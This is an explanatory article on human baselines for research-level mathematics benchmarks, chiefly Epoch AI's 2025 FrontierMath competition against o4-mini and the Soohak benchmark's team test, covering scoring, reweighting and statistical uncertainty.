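# Human mathematician baselines on research-level mathematics benchmarks

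## What is a human baseline on a mathematics benchmark?

A human baseline is the score that people reach on a benchmark's problems under stated conditions. Researchers compare AI systems' scores with it. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for marking them, so that anyone can compare AI systems on the same test. Many mathematics benchmarks consist of answer-only problems, in which the solver submits a final answer, often a whole number, and a program checks whether it is correct. Solvers get no extra credit for a proof and no credit for partial progress.

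A percentage score on a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same problems. In 2025 o4-mini, a model from OpenAI, solved 22% of a set of 23 very hard problems. That would be a poor result if any competent mathematician would solve nearly all of them, but a strong one if nobody could do better. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that teams of mathematicians and strong undergraduates averaged 19% on the same problems, so the model scored slightly above the teams' average.

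Human scores already exist for school and olympiad mathematics because people sit the exams anyway. Research mathematics has no such exams, so anyone who wants a baseline has to find mathematicians, pay them and bring them together to attempt the problems. This is probably a large part of why so few baselines exist at that level.

### FrontierMath

The 23 problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark launched in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the progress of AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians helped build it, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it could not have appeared in a model's training data. Each answer had to be in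 a form that a program can check, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics had to be less than 1%. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. The published samples include a number theory problem on Artin's conjecture on primitive roots and a problem that requires finding a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. At launch, none of the six leading models that Epoch tested could solve more than 2% of the problems.

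*FrontierMath* grades final answers, although research mathematicians mostly produce proofs. An IMO coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2024) explains this design by comparing it with olympiads. Olympiad contestants have pencil and paper and no reference books, so the problems have to be elementary and light on calculation. When such a problem has an answer, it is typically easy to guess and hard to prove, so markers have to read the proof. *FrontierMath* assumes a solver who can run code and look things up, so it can include problems whose answers come out only after the solver has understood the structure and written a program that exploits it. vEnhance calls this an imperfect replacement for a proof. The design also makes computers part of the task for both people and models, and a mathematician with the right idea and a bug in the code gets no credit for the problem.

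Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into difficulty tiers. In 2025 it described Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. These three tiers held 300 problems, 20% in Tier 1 and 40% in each of the others. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. It now describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and only Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. So a claim about "research-level" FrontierMath problems may concern Tier 3 or Tier 4, depending on its date.

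Nearly all the problems are private, to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists twelve public problems out of the 338 that remained after a June 2026 revision.

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems, and that the investor Nat Friedman had earlier funded a pilot. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and did not have it when the benchmark launched. It concedes that many of the contributing mathematicians did not know the details. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, can see the problems and most of the solutions. This matters for any comparison with people, who see the problems for the first time on the day.

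Epoch allows a partial check by withholding some solutions from OpenAI. It withholds the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and both the problems and solutions for 20 of the 48 in Tier 4. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should do worse on these held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the results for GPT-5.4 Pro. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 42% of the held-out problems and 52% of the rest, which is consistent with access having helped. In Tier 4, it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the rest. Neither gap is statistically significant. With held-out sets this small, the check could detect gross leakage but not a modest advantage.

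### "Hours or days"

The best-known statement about human effort on FrontierMath is that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or even days, which comes from the launch announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues. Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

These estimates come from the people who wrote and reviewed the problems. The launch announcement includes no timed trial of mathematicians on the problems, but it does include the impressions of two Fields medallists who read some of the harder ones. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the problems he looked at, none of which was really in his area. Terence Tao thought that, short of a real expert in the field, the best hope in the near term was something like a graduate student in a related field, together with an AI and a lot of algebra software. Both opinions are good evidence that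 the problems are hard, but they don't measure how many of them mathematicians can solve. Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless compared the models' 2% with the "collective prowess of the mathematics community", for which they had no score.

In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said he did not much like using solving time to think about difficulty. The best students in the world get about an hour and a half for an IMO problem. Litt said a professional mathematician would take longer on many of the same problems, because professionals fiddle around and lack the motivation of a contest. On that view, even a measured solving time depends on the solver and their motivation as well as the problem, and the FrontierMath estimate specifies only the problem with any precision.

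### What a baseline has to fix

An early attempt to measure a human baseline shows how much the result depends on the test conditions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The language models of the day solved between 3% and 7% of them. For a rough human comparison, the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand.

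A student who did not like mathematics solved 8 of the 20 problems, or 40%. One who was ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. A student who had qualified several times for the USA Mathematical Olympiad and a three-time IMO gold medallist each solved 18, or 90%.

"Human level" on these 20 problems could mean anything from 40% to 100%, depending on who is tested and under what rules. The mean score was 72%, but it averages over an arbitrary mix of people. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips, so a calculator might have raised that score by ten points. Participants also had only an hour, or three minutes per problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. The top AI models were scoring above 90% on MATH by late 2024, but the problem of choosing a human score to compare them with carried over to harder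 mathematics.

Anyone who measures a human baseline has to settle at least the following:

- Who takes part. Between one university student and another, this was worth 50 points on MATH. Research mathematics adds a difficulty of its own, because an expert in number theory may be close to a beginner in topology.
- Whether people work alone or in teams. A team can cover more fields, but it also spends more person-hours, the number of people multiplied by the hours each worked. Five people in a room for four hours is 20 person-hours.
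- How long they get.
- Which tools they may use: paper only, a calculator, their own code, the web, or another AI system.
- Which problems they see. A random draw, like the one from MATH, stands in for the whole benchmark. A selection to suit the participants gives them a fairer chance to show their reasoning, but their score no longer carries over directly to the full set.
- What they earn. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, the call for participants in 2025, offered $150 a head and a share in a prize pool for the best. If Litt is right about motivation, money and rivalry are part of the measurement.
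- How to turn several people's or teams' answers into one number.

A recent experiment in a different field suggests that these details can change whether a model beats the human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on questions about pictures, varying only how long they saw the picture and whether they read the question first. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 67% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the score from the brief viewing and 6 beat the score from the unlimited viewing. The models and questions were the same throughout, so for seven models, whether AI beat humans depended on how the people were tested.

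Few readers could have spotted such a choice from the published record. Kang and colleagues also reviewed the reports on 101 benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 gave a time limit for the human participants. More than a quarter of the 101 gave a human score without the number of participants. A few seconds would hardly matter on a mathematics problem that takes an afternoon, but there is no obvious reason why the difference between four hours and four days should matter less than a few seconds do in a picture-viewing task.

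*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes rules for human baselines. Developers who cite a baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any important difference between the human test and the AI's. Developers without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

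### From answers to a score

Four kinds of score are common in comparisons of people and AI on mathematics. The average team score is the share of problems each human team solved, averaged over the teams. The combined score is the share of problems that at least one team solved. For a model, pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts.

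Suppose that three teams and one model all try the same five problems, and that the model gets three separate attempts at the whole set:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | solved | solved | – | – | – | 40% |
| Team B | solved | – | solved | – | – | 40% |
| Team C | solved | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| Model, attempt 1 | solved | – | – | solved | – | 40% |
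| Model, attempt 2 | solved | solved | – | – | – | 40% |
| Model, attempt 3 | solved | – | – | solved | – | 40% |

The average team score is 33%, the mean of 40%, 40% and 20%. The combined score is 60%, because between them the teams solved problems 1, 2 and 3. The model scored 40% on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 40%. Its pass@3 is 60%, because it solved problems 1, 2 and 4 over the three attempts. The model's pass@1 is higher than the average team score but well below the combined score. Its pass@3 equals the combined score, although the model and the teams did not solve the same three problems.

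The difference between one attempt and many is large in practice too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Lucky guesses can hardly account for the rise, because the answers are hard to guess. On some problems the model finds the right approach in one run and misses it in the next.

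## How did mathematicians do in the 2025 FrontierMath competition?

On March 30, 2025, about forty mathematicians and students in eight teams spent four and a half hours on 23 FrontierMath problems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Epoch AI organised the competition, with funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and compared the teams with the AI model o4-mini on the same problems. The average team solved slightly fewer problems than o4-mini, but the teams combined solved more.

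Epoch AI wanted a human score partly because FrontierMath is private. Earlier that month, Epoch's Elliot Glazer wrote on the forum LessWrong that keeping the benchmark private makes it harder for the public to understand what a rise in AI scores means, and that the competition would establish "a sort of human baseline". The scores published at the time were confusing because OpenAI had announced two results each for its models o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%, and Glazer did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher figures.

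### Who took part

In its call for participants, Epoch AI warned that it might have to choose among the mathematicians who signed up. Applicants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong record in mathematics competitions. A PhD usually means deep knowledge of one field, while competition results mostly reflect speed on short problems that need little background.

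Epoch would have preferred all-expert teams, but most teams had about as many undergraduates as experts. It also defined "expert" fairly loosely. Someone could qualify by holding a graduate degree in a field, or working towards a PhD in it, and naming that field as their preferred area, so a first-year doctoral student might have counted. Epoch's estimate that a typical FrontierMath problem takes hours is for a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics, and some of the competition's experts probably had less experience than that.

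Each team had four or five members, and since about forty people competed, most teams must have had five, with two or three experts on a typical team. The harder problems covered four fields, and no team had an expert in all of them. A team without a topologist had little chance on the topology problems, however good its other members were. Epoch AI therefore thinks the average team score is probably a bit lower than a team with all the necessary knowledge would get. The model had no comparable gaps, which gave it an advantage over the teams.

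Most participants also came from the Boston area. Epoch says the mathematical community there is famously short of experts in analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus.

### The problems

Epoch chose the 23 problems because they needed less background than most or suited the participants' backgrounds, rather than drawing them at random. Seven were "general" problems from Tiers 1 and 2 that a smart undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were "advanced" problems from Tier 3 in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch removed an eighth general problem because its author was one of the competitors.

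Epoch deliberately made this selection, which favoured people. The full benchmark covers fields from number theory to differential geometry, and no mathematician knows current research in all of them. If the problems had been drawn at random, the teams would have failed many of them only because no member knew the relevant theory. Epoch wanted to compare people and models on mathematical reasoning, which it had mainly designed FrontierMath to test. It accepts that broad knowledge is a real advantage of AI systems, and it thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if that knowledge counts.

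The four advanced fields did not include analysis, although FrontierMath has analysis problems. Epoch chose the advanced problems to suit the experts who came, so the omission is probably due to the shortage of analysts in Boston. That shortage would have hurt the teams much more if Epoch had kept the benchmark's own mix of topics.

### Points and prizes

Teams earned one point for each general problem they answered correctly and two for each advanced problem. Epoch also gave a team one extra point for each domain in which it had at least one correct answer, counting the general problems as one domain and the four advanced fields as four more. A team's first correct answer in topology was therefore worth three points, and its second was worth two. The maximum score was 44 points: 7 for the general problems, 32 for the advanced ones and 5 for the domains.

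Epoch used this scoring system because it wanted answers from several fields and was concerned that teams might otherwise solve only general problems. The system also rewarded teams for trying difficult problems. When Epoch calculated the human baseline, however, it weighted every problem equally.

Suppose that one team solves four general problems, while another solves one general problem and one in topology. Both teams have five points, but the baseline uses the percentage of problems solved, which is 17% for the first team and 9% for the second. A team that wanted to win might sensibly spend an hour on a topology problem worth three points, even if it could have solved more problems by spending that hour on general ones. This may have lowered the teams' average percentage somewhat. The model attempted each problem separately, so it did not have to divide its time between them.

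In its call for participants, Epoch AI guaranteed everyone $150 and offered top performers a share of a $10,000 pool. It later reported that the top three teams received $1,000, $800 and $400, and that the other participants received $150. It did not specify whether the prizes were per team or per member.

The prizes were probably per person, although Epoch may have changed its plans after the call. Prizes for whole teams would add up to $2,200, leaving $7,800 of the pool unaccounted for. If each member received the full amount, the total would be between $8,800, for three teams of four, and $11,000, for three teams of five. It would equal the $10,000 pool exactly if the winning team had four members and the other two had five.

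This affects how much incentive participants had to try hard. If the prize was per person, each member of the winning team earned $1,000 for an afternoon's work. If the team split it, each earned $200 or $250, not much more than the $150 that members of losing teams received.

### Rules for the teams and the model

Participants could use their laptops to search the internet and write code in any language. They could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Apart from the ban on consulting outside colleagues, these conditions are closer to how mathematicians normally work than a written exam would be.

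The comparison used o4-mini-medium, which is o4-mini set to a medium amount of reasoning. Epoch AI described it as the state of the art on FrontierMath at the time. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the usual procedure for testing models on the benchmark. The model can think at length and run Python code with a few mathematics libraries. Each run must finish within 30 seconds and cannot reuse anything defined in an earlier run. The model then submits a small program that returns its answer. The instructions provide no web search tool.

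The model could also process only a limited amount of text. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a limit of one million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes, but that was in November 2025, just after Epoch had raised the limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a limit of 100,000 tokens and a single attempt for Epoch's test of o4-mini in April 2025. If Epoch used the same settings for the competition problems, people had clearly better tools. They could look up a theorem, or leave a program running for twenty minutes while they worked on something else.

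However, participants had much less time than the problems seem to demand. A team that worked on all 23 problems as a group, one at a time, would have had less than 12 minutes for each. If the members divided the problems among themselves, one person could have spent a little under an hour on each, well short of the "hours or days" the creators estimated. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

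The model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem, so it could attempt all 23 one after another in roughly two to eight hours, without skipping any to save time. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time, so the short session favoured the model.

### The results

The teams generally solved between three and six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), with an average of 4.4 (19%). Between them, they solved eight different problems, for a combined score of about 35%. The AI model o4-mini-medium solved five (22%).

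The model beat the average team by only 0.6 of a problem. With one fewer correct answer, it would have scored 17% and finished below the average. The top teams, with six correct answers, did better than the model. Given the small sample, Epoch considers the model and the average team roughly on par.

All five problems that the model solved were among the eight that at least one team had solved. If the model had solved five of the 23 problems at random, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 600. Evidently, many of the same problems were easy for both people and the model. The teams also tended to solve the same problems as one another. The eight teams averaged 19%, which means about 35 correct answers in total, all on the same eight problems, so an average of more than four teams solved each one.

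Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini in Epoch's preliminary tests. Google, unlike OpenAI, has no access to the private problems. If access had given o4-mini a large advantage on these 23 problems, it would probably have solved at least one that Gemini did not. The test is too small to rule out a modest advantage.

Epoch also points out that similar scores do not show that people and models solve problems in similar ways. A model might guess an answer from a pattern without working through the mathematics, and a human team might spot a pattern in its computer output and submit the next term. The final answers alone do not show whether either happened.

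The results look different once the problems are separated by how much knowledge they require. Epoch gives each FrontierMath problem a rating for background, and eight of the 23 need no more than an undergraduate's. At least one of these eight must have come from the advanced set, since there were only seven general problems. On these eight, o4-mini-medium scored about 50%, the average team did about as well, and the combined score was 75%. Subtracting from the totals gives the results for the other 15:

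| Background needed | Problems | Solved by o4-mini-medium | Solved by the average team | Solved by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate or less | 8 | 4 | about 4 | 6 |
| More than undergraduate | 15 | 1 | probably less than 1 | 2 |
| All | 23 | 5 | 4.4 | 8 |

Almost all the teams' correct answers came from problems that need little background, even though Epoch had recruited specialists and chosen advanced problems to suit them. There may have been too few experts in each field or too little time, or the problems may have been too hard for most people with a graduate education, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

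The results also provide very little information about the competition's most demanding mathematics. Of the 15 problems that need more than an undergraduate background, the model solved one and the teams solved two between them. Epoch based its estimate of a 30–50% human baseline for the whole benchmark on this same small set of answers, adjusting for the choice of problems.

### Possible errors in the problems

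Some of the 15 problems that no team solved may have been faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems from which Epoch had chosen the competition set, or 43% in total. At the same rate, about ten of the 23 competition problems would have contained an error. This estimate is rough because the 23 were not a random sample and some errors would not have affected the marking.

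Epoch AI fixed errors in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In one, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch could mark the models' existing answers again. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch had to run the models again on a corrected version. Repeating a test is easy with a model but much harder with forty people who have already seen the problem and left.

Faulty problems would tend to lower the scores of both people and models, so the teams' 19% and 35% may both be underestimates. Correcting the faults could also change who came out ahead. If Epoch had marked five teams' correct answers to one problem as wrong, and the model had not solved that problem, the corrected team average would be exactly five problems, the same as the model's score.

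## What does the competition say about FrontierMath as a whole?

Epoch AI estimates that the most informative human baseline for the full FrontierMath benchmark is between 30% and 50%. On the 23 competition problems, the average team score was 19% and the combined score was 35%. Epoch got the higher range by recalculating these scores to account for the benchmark's different mix of difficulty.

Before that adjustment, Epoch estimated human performance on the competition problems at about 20–30%. It thought the average team score of 19% was a bit too low, given the gaps in the teams' expertise, and the combined score of 35% a bit too optimistic, because it gives people about eight attempts and the model one. The adjustment raised the average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch's final range covers almost the whole span from 30% to 52%, although Epoch had lowered the top of the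 unadjusted range from 35% to 30%. The same reduction would have put the top of the adjusted range closer to 45%.

### How the reweighting works

The competition had many more Tier 3 problems than the benchmark does, proportionally, and far fewer from Tier 2:

| Tier | Share of competition | Number of competition problems | Share of full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about undergraduate level) | 17% | 4 | 20% |
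| 2 (about graduate level) | 13% | 3 | 40% |
| 3 (about research level) | 70% | 16 | 40% |

Reweighting means recomputing a score so that each tier counts as much as it does in the full benchmark. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of problems solved in each tier, the formula is:

reweighted score = 0.20 × p₁ + 0.40 × p₂ + 0.40 × p₃

Epoch's results are enough to work out the number of correct answers in each tier. The AI model in the competition, o4-mini, solved five problems and had a reweighted score of about 37%, which is possible only if one of the five was in Tier 1, two were in Tier 2 and two were in Tier 3. Between them, the teams solved those five problems and three more, and their score of 52% is possible only if the extra three were all in Tier 1.

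| | Tier 1 (of 4) | Tier 2 (of 3) | Tier 3 (of 16) | Unadjusted score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 2 | 2 | 22% | 37% |
| At least one team | 4 | 2 | 2 | 35% | 52% |

For the teams, the sum is 0.20 × 4/4 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16, or 20 + 26.7 + 5 points. If this reconstruction is right, the teams' whole lead over o4-mini came from the easiest tier. On the research-level problems, the eight teams together solved the same two that o4-mini did.

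More than half of the reweighted score of 52% comes from two correct answers in Tier 2. In the unadjusted score, every problem is worth 4.3 points. After reweighting, a Tier 1 problem is worth 5 points, a Tier 2 problem 13.3 and a Tier 3 problem 2.5. The reweighted score would have been 38% if the teams had solved only one Tier 2 problem, and 65% if they had solved all three.

The average team score depends on the same three problems. To average about 30%, teams must have solved a mean of roughly 1 to 1.5 of them, which would account for 13 to 20 of the 30 points.

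The result also depends on which version of the benchmark the weights come from. The weights of 20%, 40% and 40% reflect the February 2025 version of FrontierMath. Epoch had earlier announced a mix of 25%, 50% and 25%, which reflected the November 2024 version. With those earlier weights, the same answers would give the teams a combined score of 61% and the model 43%.

### Checking the formula on o4-mini

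Epoch AI could test the method on o4-mini because it had also run the model on the full benchmark. The formula predicts about 37%, but the model scored 19%. Chance in the full evaluation cannot explain the 18-point gap, since the standard error on the 290 private problems is only two or three points. Epoch later reported that o4-mini had solved 33% of those problems at least once in 20 runs, which is still below the prediction.

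Epoch suggests that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than average for those tiers. This seems likely, because Epoch wanted general problems that a smart undergraduate could attempt. Tier 2 as a whole is at about graduate level, so the three Tier 2 problems that qualified were probably among the more accessible ones. The formula treats them as typical of the whole tier, which makes up 40% of the benchmark. Epoch says this is hard to correct for afterwards, and doubts that its method of adjustment is "really any good".

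Luck could also have produced much of the gap. If o4-mini solves 20% of all Tier 2 problems, it would still get at least two out of three right about one time in ten. With only one right, the formula would have given 23%, close to the actual score. Three problems are too few to tell whether the model was lucky or the problems were easy.

Another possibility is that the tiers are a poor guide to what models find hard. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini-high solved 28% of Tier 3 in OpenAI's own tests, barely below its average for the benchmark. The post speculates that a similar share of the problems at each level happened to need few ideas. Epoch's pooled results from many models show higher solve rates in the lower tiers, so the tiers track difficulty somewhat. But if difficulty varies widely within a tier, a handful of problems cannot represent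 that tier well, whatever the weights.

The 19% is also questionable because it comes from the version of FrontierMath that Epoch later found to be full of errors. In October 2025, Epoch still cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%, far below what its June 2026 revision found. Scores on the revised version are "higher across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's results page for the model, *o4-mini*, lists a score of 36%, almost exactly what the formula predicted, on what appears to be the revised benchmark.

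The match is less impressive than it looks. The 36% appears to be for o4-mini with high reasoning effort, while the competition used the medium setting. Epoch AI had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, so some of the increase may not come from corrected errors. Epoch marked the competition answers against the old problems too, so errors could explain the failed check only if the competition set contained fewer of them than the rest of the benchmark. Running o4-mini on the revised problems at its original settings would help settle this.

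### What the failed check means for the human score

If easy lower-tier problems inflated the model's reweighted score, they probably inflated the teams' scores too. The size of the correction depends on where the inflation occurred.

The model's actual score was about half of its predicted score. The simplest correction assumes the same ratio for people, which lowers the human figures from 30% and 52% to about 15% and 26%.

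The correction is smaller if only the competition's Tier 2 problems were unusually easy. If o4-mini's results in the other two tiers were typical, at 25% in Tier 1 and 12.5% in Tier 3, it would need to solve only about 22% of Tier 2 to reach 19% overall. That is a third of its Tier 2 rate in the competition. Cutting the teams' Tier 2 results by the same proportion gives an average team score of about 20% and a combined score of 34%, close to the unadjusted 19% and 35%. On this assumption, the competition's easier Tier 2 problems roughly offset its surplus of Tier 3 problems.

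Neither correction is reliable, because a problem that is easy for a model may be hard for people, and vice versa. But the corrections show that the evidence for 30% as the lower end is weak. The competition data support a human baseline of 20% for the full benchmark about as well as one of 30%. A baseline of 50% requires both the combined score and a formula that failed its only test.

The reweighting also doesn't correct for the choice of topics. Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would estimate how people do on FrontierMath when the problems suit their background, and the same eight teams would presumably do worse on a random sample of its problems. But teams with the right experts and more than an afternoon might score well above any of these figures.

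### Sampling error on 23 problems

Even without reweighting, 23 problems give only a rough measurement. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true solving rates reasonably compatible with the result. The usual formula for the interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The formula works badly on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set. Even with 100 problems, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

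Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that copes better with small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for tests with right-or-wrong answers. If p is the share solved, n the number of problems and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

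o4-mini answered five of 23 problems correctly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 10% to 42%. (The usual normal approximation gives 5% to 39%.) The interval for the combined score, eight out of 23, is 19% to 55%. For Tier 2, where the model answered two of three problems correctly, the interval is 21% to 94%. Tier 2 makes up 40% of the reweighted score, so the uncertainty from those three problems alone spans about 29 percentage points of that score.

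These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are calculated as if the problems were a random sample from the set of interest, but Epoch chose them deliberately. Adding a hundred problems chosen in the same way would narrow the intervals but would not correct any bias from that selection.

The average team score comes from eight teams, so one bad performance affects it less than it would affect the model's single run. But all eight teams had the same 23 problems, so an unusually easy or hard set would have raised or lowered all their scores.

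Giving people and the model the same problems helps in comparing them. An easy set benefits both, so the difference between them can be less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. Bowyer and colleagues describe a paired method that takes the difference between the two results on each problem, then calculates the average difference and its standard error. Here, a problem solved by the model and half the teams would count as +0.5, and one solved by half the teams but not the model would count as −0.5. The 15 problems that nobody solved count as zero.

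On average, the model scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the teams. The standard error of this difference depends on how the teams' roughly 35 correct answers were spread over the eight problems that at least one team solved. If about the same number of teams solved each of the eight, the standard error is about 6 points. It would be smallest, at about 2 points, if nearly every team had solved the five problems the model solved and only one team had solved each of the other three. Even then, the 95% interval would extend roughly four points either side of the estimate and include zero.

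So the competition had too few problems to distinguish 19% from 22%. With the more even spread, it would take about 450 problems to show a gap of this size clearly, more than FrontierMath contains. The results do make some large differences unlikely. They would have looked very different if typical teams of this kind, or o4-mini, could solve most of these problems in an afternoon.

The gap between the model's 22% and the teams' combined 35% is larger, but it comes from three problems that at least one team solved and the model did not. The model solved no problem that all the teams missed. If each of those three problems had been equally likely to favour the teams or the model, all three would have favoured the teams one time in eight.

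### The eight problems that need less background

Epoch also tried a baseline that avoids the reweighting by counting only the eight problems that need no more than an undergraduate's background. On those problems, o4-mini and the average team each scored about 50%, and the teams combined scored 75%.

This comes closer to comparing reasoning alone, because missing knowledge should rarely have stopped a team. The background ratings also differ from the tiers. The reconstructed tier results imply that at least two of the eight problems came from Tier 3, and that at least one Tier 1 problem was left out because it required more background. A FrontierMath problem labeled research-level does not always require knowledge of research-level theory.

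Epoch cautioned that cutting the sample from 23 problems to eight makes the result much noisier and somewhat defeats the purpose of the competition's scoring system, which had encouraged teams to spend time on advanced problems. With only eight problems, the Wilson interval is 22% to 78% for a score of four and 41% to 93% for a score of six.

Epoch calls the result broadly similar to the one for all 23 problems, since the model again roughly matches the average team and falls short of the combined score. But the 50% and 75% scores are not estimates for the full benchmark, where many problems need much more background. Based on these scores, people and o4-mini seem to have been about equally good at the more accessible mathematics in the set, though the margin of error is wide enough that either could have been substantially better.

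## Why did researchers score below the best undergraduates on the Soohak benchmark?

The researchers probably scored lower because most of the problems were contest or undergraduate problems, and the teams had little time for each one. Soohak is a mathematics benchmark from 2026 whose human test compared a team of PhD holders with four teams of students. Two of the student teams, both made up of mathematics majors with olympiad medals, beat the researchers. There was only one team of researchers, so the result is weak evidence about researchers in general.

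The FrontierMath competition could not address this question, because most of its teams mixed undergraduates with experts.

### The benchmark and its human test

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 439 new problems by 64 mathematicians. South Korea's science ministry paid about $550,000 for the project because it needed a test for a national competition to build AI models. The main part, the Challenge set, has 340 problems at graduate level or close to research, each graded only on the final answer, which is a whole number. The other 99 are submissions the organisers rejected for logical flaws or missing assumptions, and a solver gets credit for pointing out what is wrong. A companion set, Soohak-Mini, has 702 easier problems, ranging from school olympiads to early graduate courses. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the best model in the paper, averaged 30% on the Challenge set.

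For the human test, Son and colleagues recruited 25 people and grouped them by background:

| Team | Members | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A | Computer science students | Long olympiad experience, including two IMO bronze medals |
| B | Mathematics undergraduates | One IMO silver medal and several medals from other contests |
| C | Mathematics majors | Two IMO gold medals and one silver, plus programming contest medals |
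| D | Mathematics majors | Mostly programming and informatics contests |
| E | Researchers | Five PhDs in mathematics and computer science; most members have published mathematical research |

Every team had the same 79 problems, 30 from the Challenge set and 49 "calibration" problems, which appear to come from Soohak-Mini. The time limit was nominally 4.5 hours. Participants each received $340 and could write code, use computer algebra systems and search the internet, but not use language models. Only correct final answers counted, and the models had one attempt at each problem.

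Son and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully standardise conditions across sessions, and they had the impression that people were more engaged when they shared a room than when they worked in isolation. They do not say which teams worked in which setting, so a reader cannot tell whether the researchers had the more engaging one.

### Accuracy and coverage

The five teams together solved 40 of the 79 problems (50.6%). Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 (60.8%) and was the only model to beat their combined score. Several models beat team B, the best single team.

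| | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted problems | Share of all 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | 38 | 30 | 8 | 79% | 38% |
| Team C | 44 | 25 | 19 | 57% | 32% |
| At least one team | – | 40 | – | – | 51% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 48 | – | – | 61% |

Son and colleagues don't give the researchers' score in the text, but they rank them below teams B and C, so the researchers solved at most 24 problems (30%).

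Team B's members divided the problems among themselves and checked one another's answers, while team C's worked in parallel and competed with each other. Team C attempted six more problems but made 11 more mistakes. If team C had been as accurate as team B, it would have solved about 35 of the 44 problems it attempted and won comfortably.

These numbers seem to support checking, but they could have other explanations. Team B may have picked easier problems, or team C may have submitted more guesses. The paper mentions no penalty for a wrong answer, so a guess in the last few minutes could only help.

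Team B missed more problems by not attempting them (41) than by answering wrongly (8), and other teams solved ten that it missed. Son and colleagues noticed that people tended to avoid long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially hard, while the models' effort was similar whatever the length. So some of Gemini-3-Pro's lead over each team probably comes from attempting everything. Its 61% on the whole set is not directly comparable with team B's 79% on the problems the team chose to attempt.

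### What kind of mathematics was in the test?

Son and colleagues attribute the researchers' lower scores to a "task-format mismatch, not an ability gap". They argue that a short session favours people trained in contests to look for short solutions, and that a broad set of problems gives specialists few chances to use their expertise.

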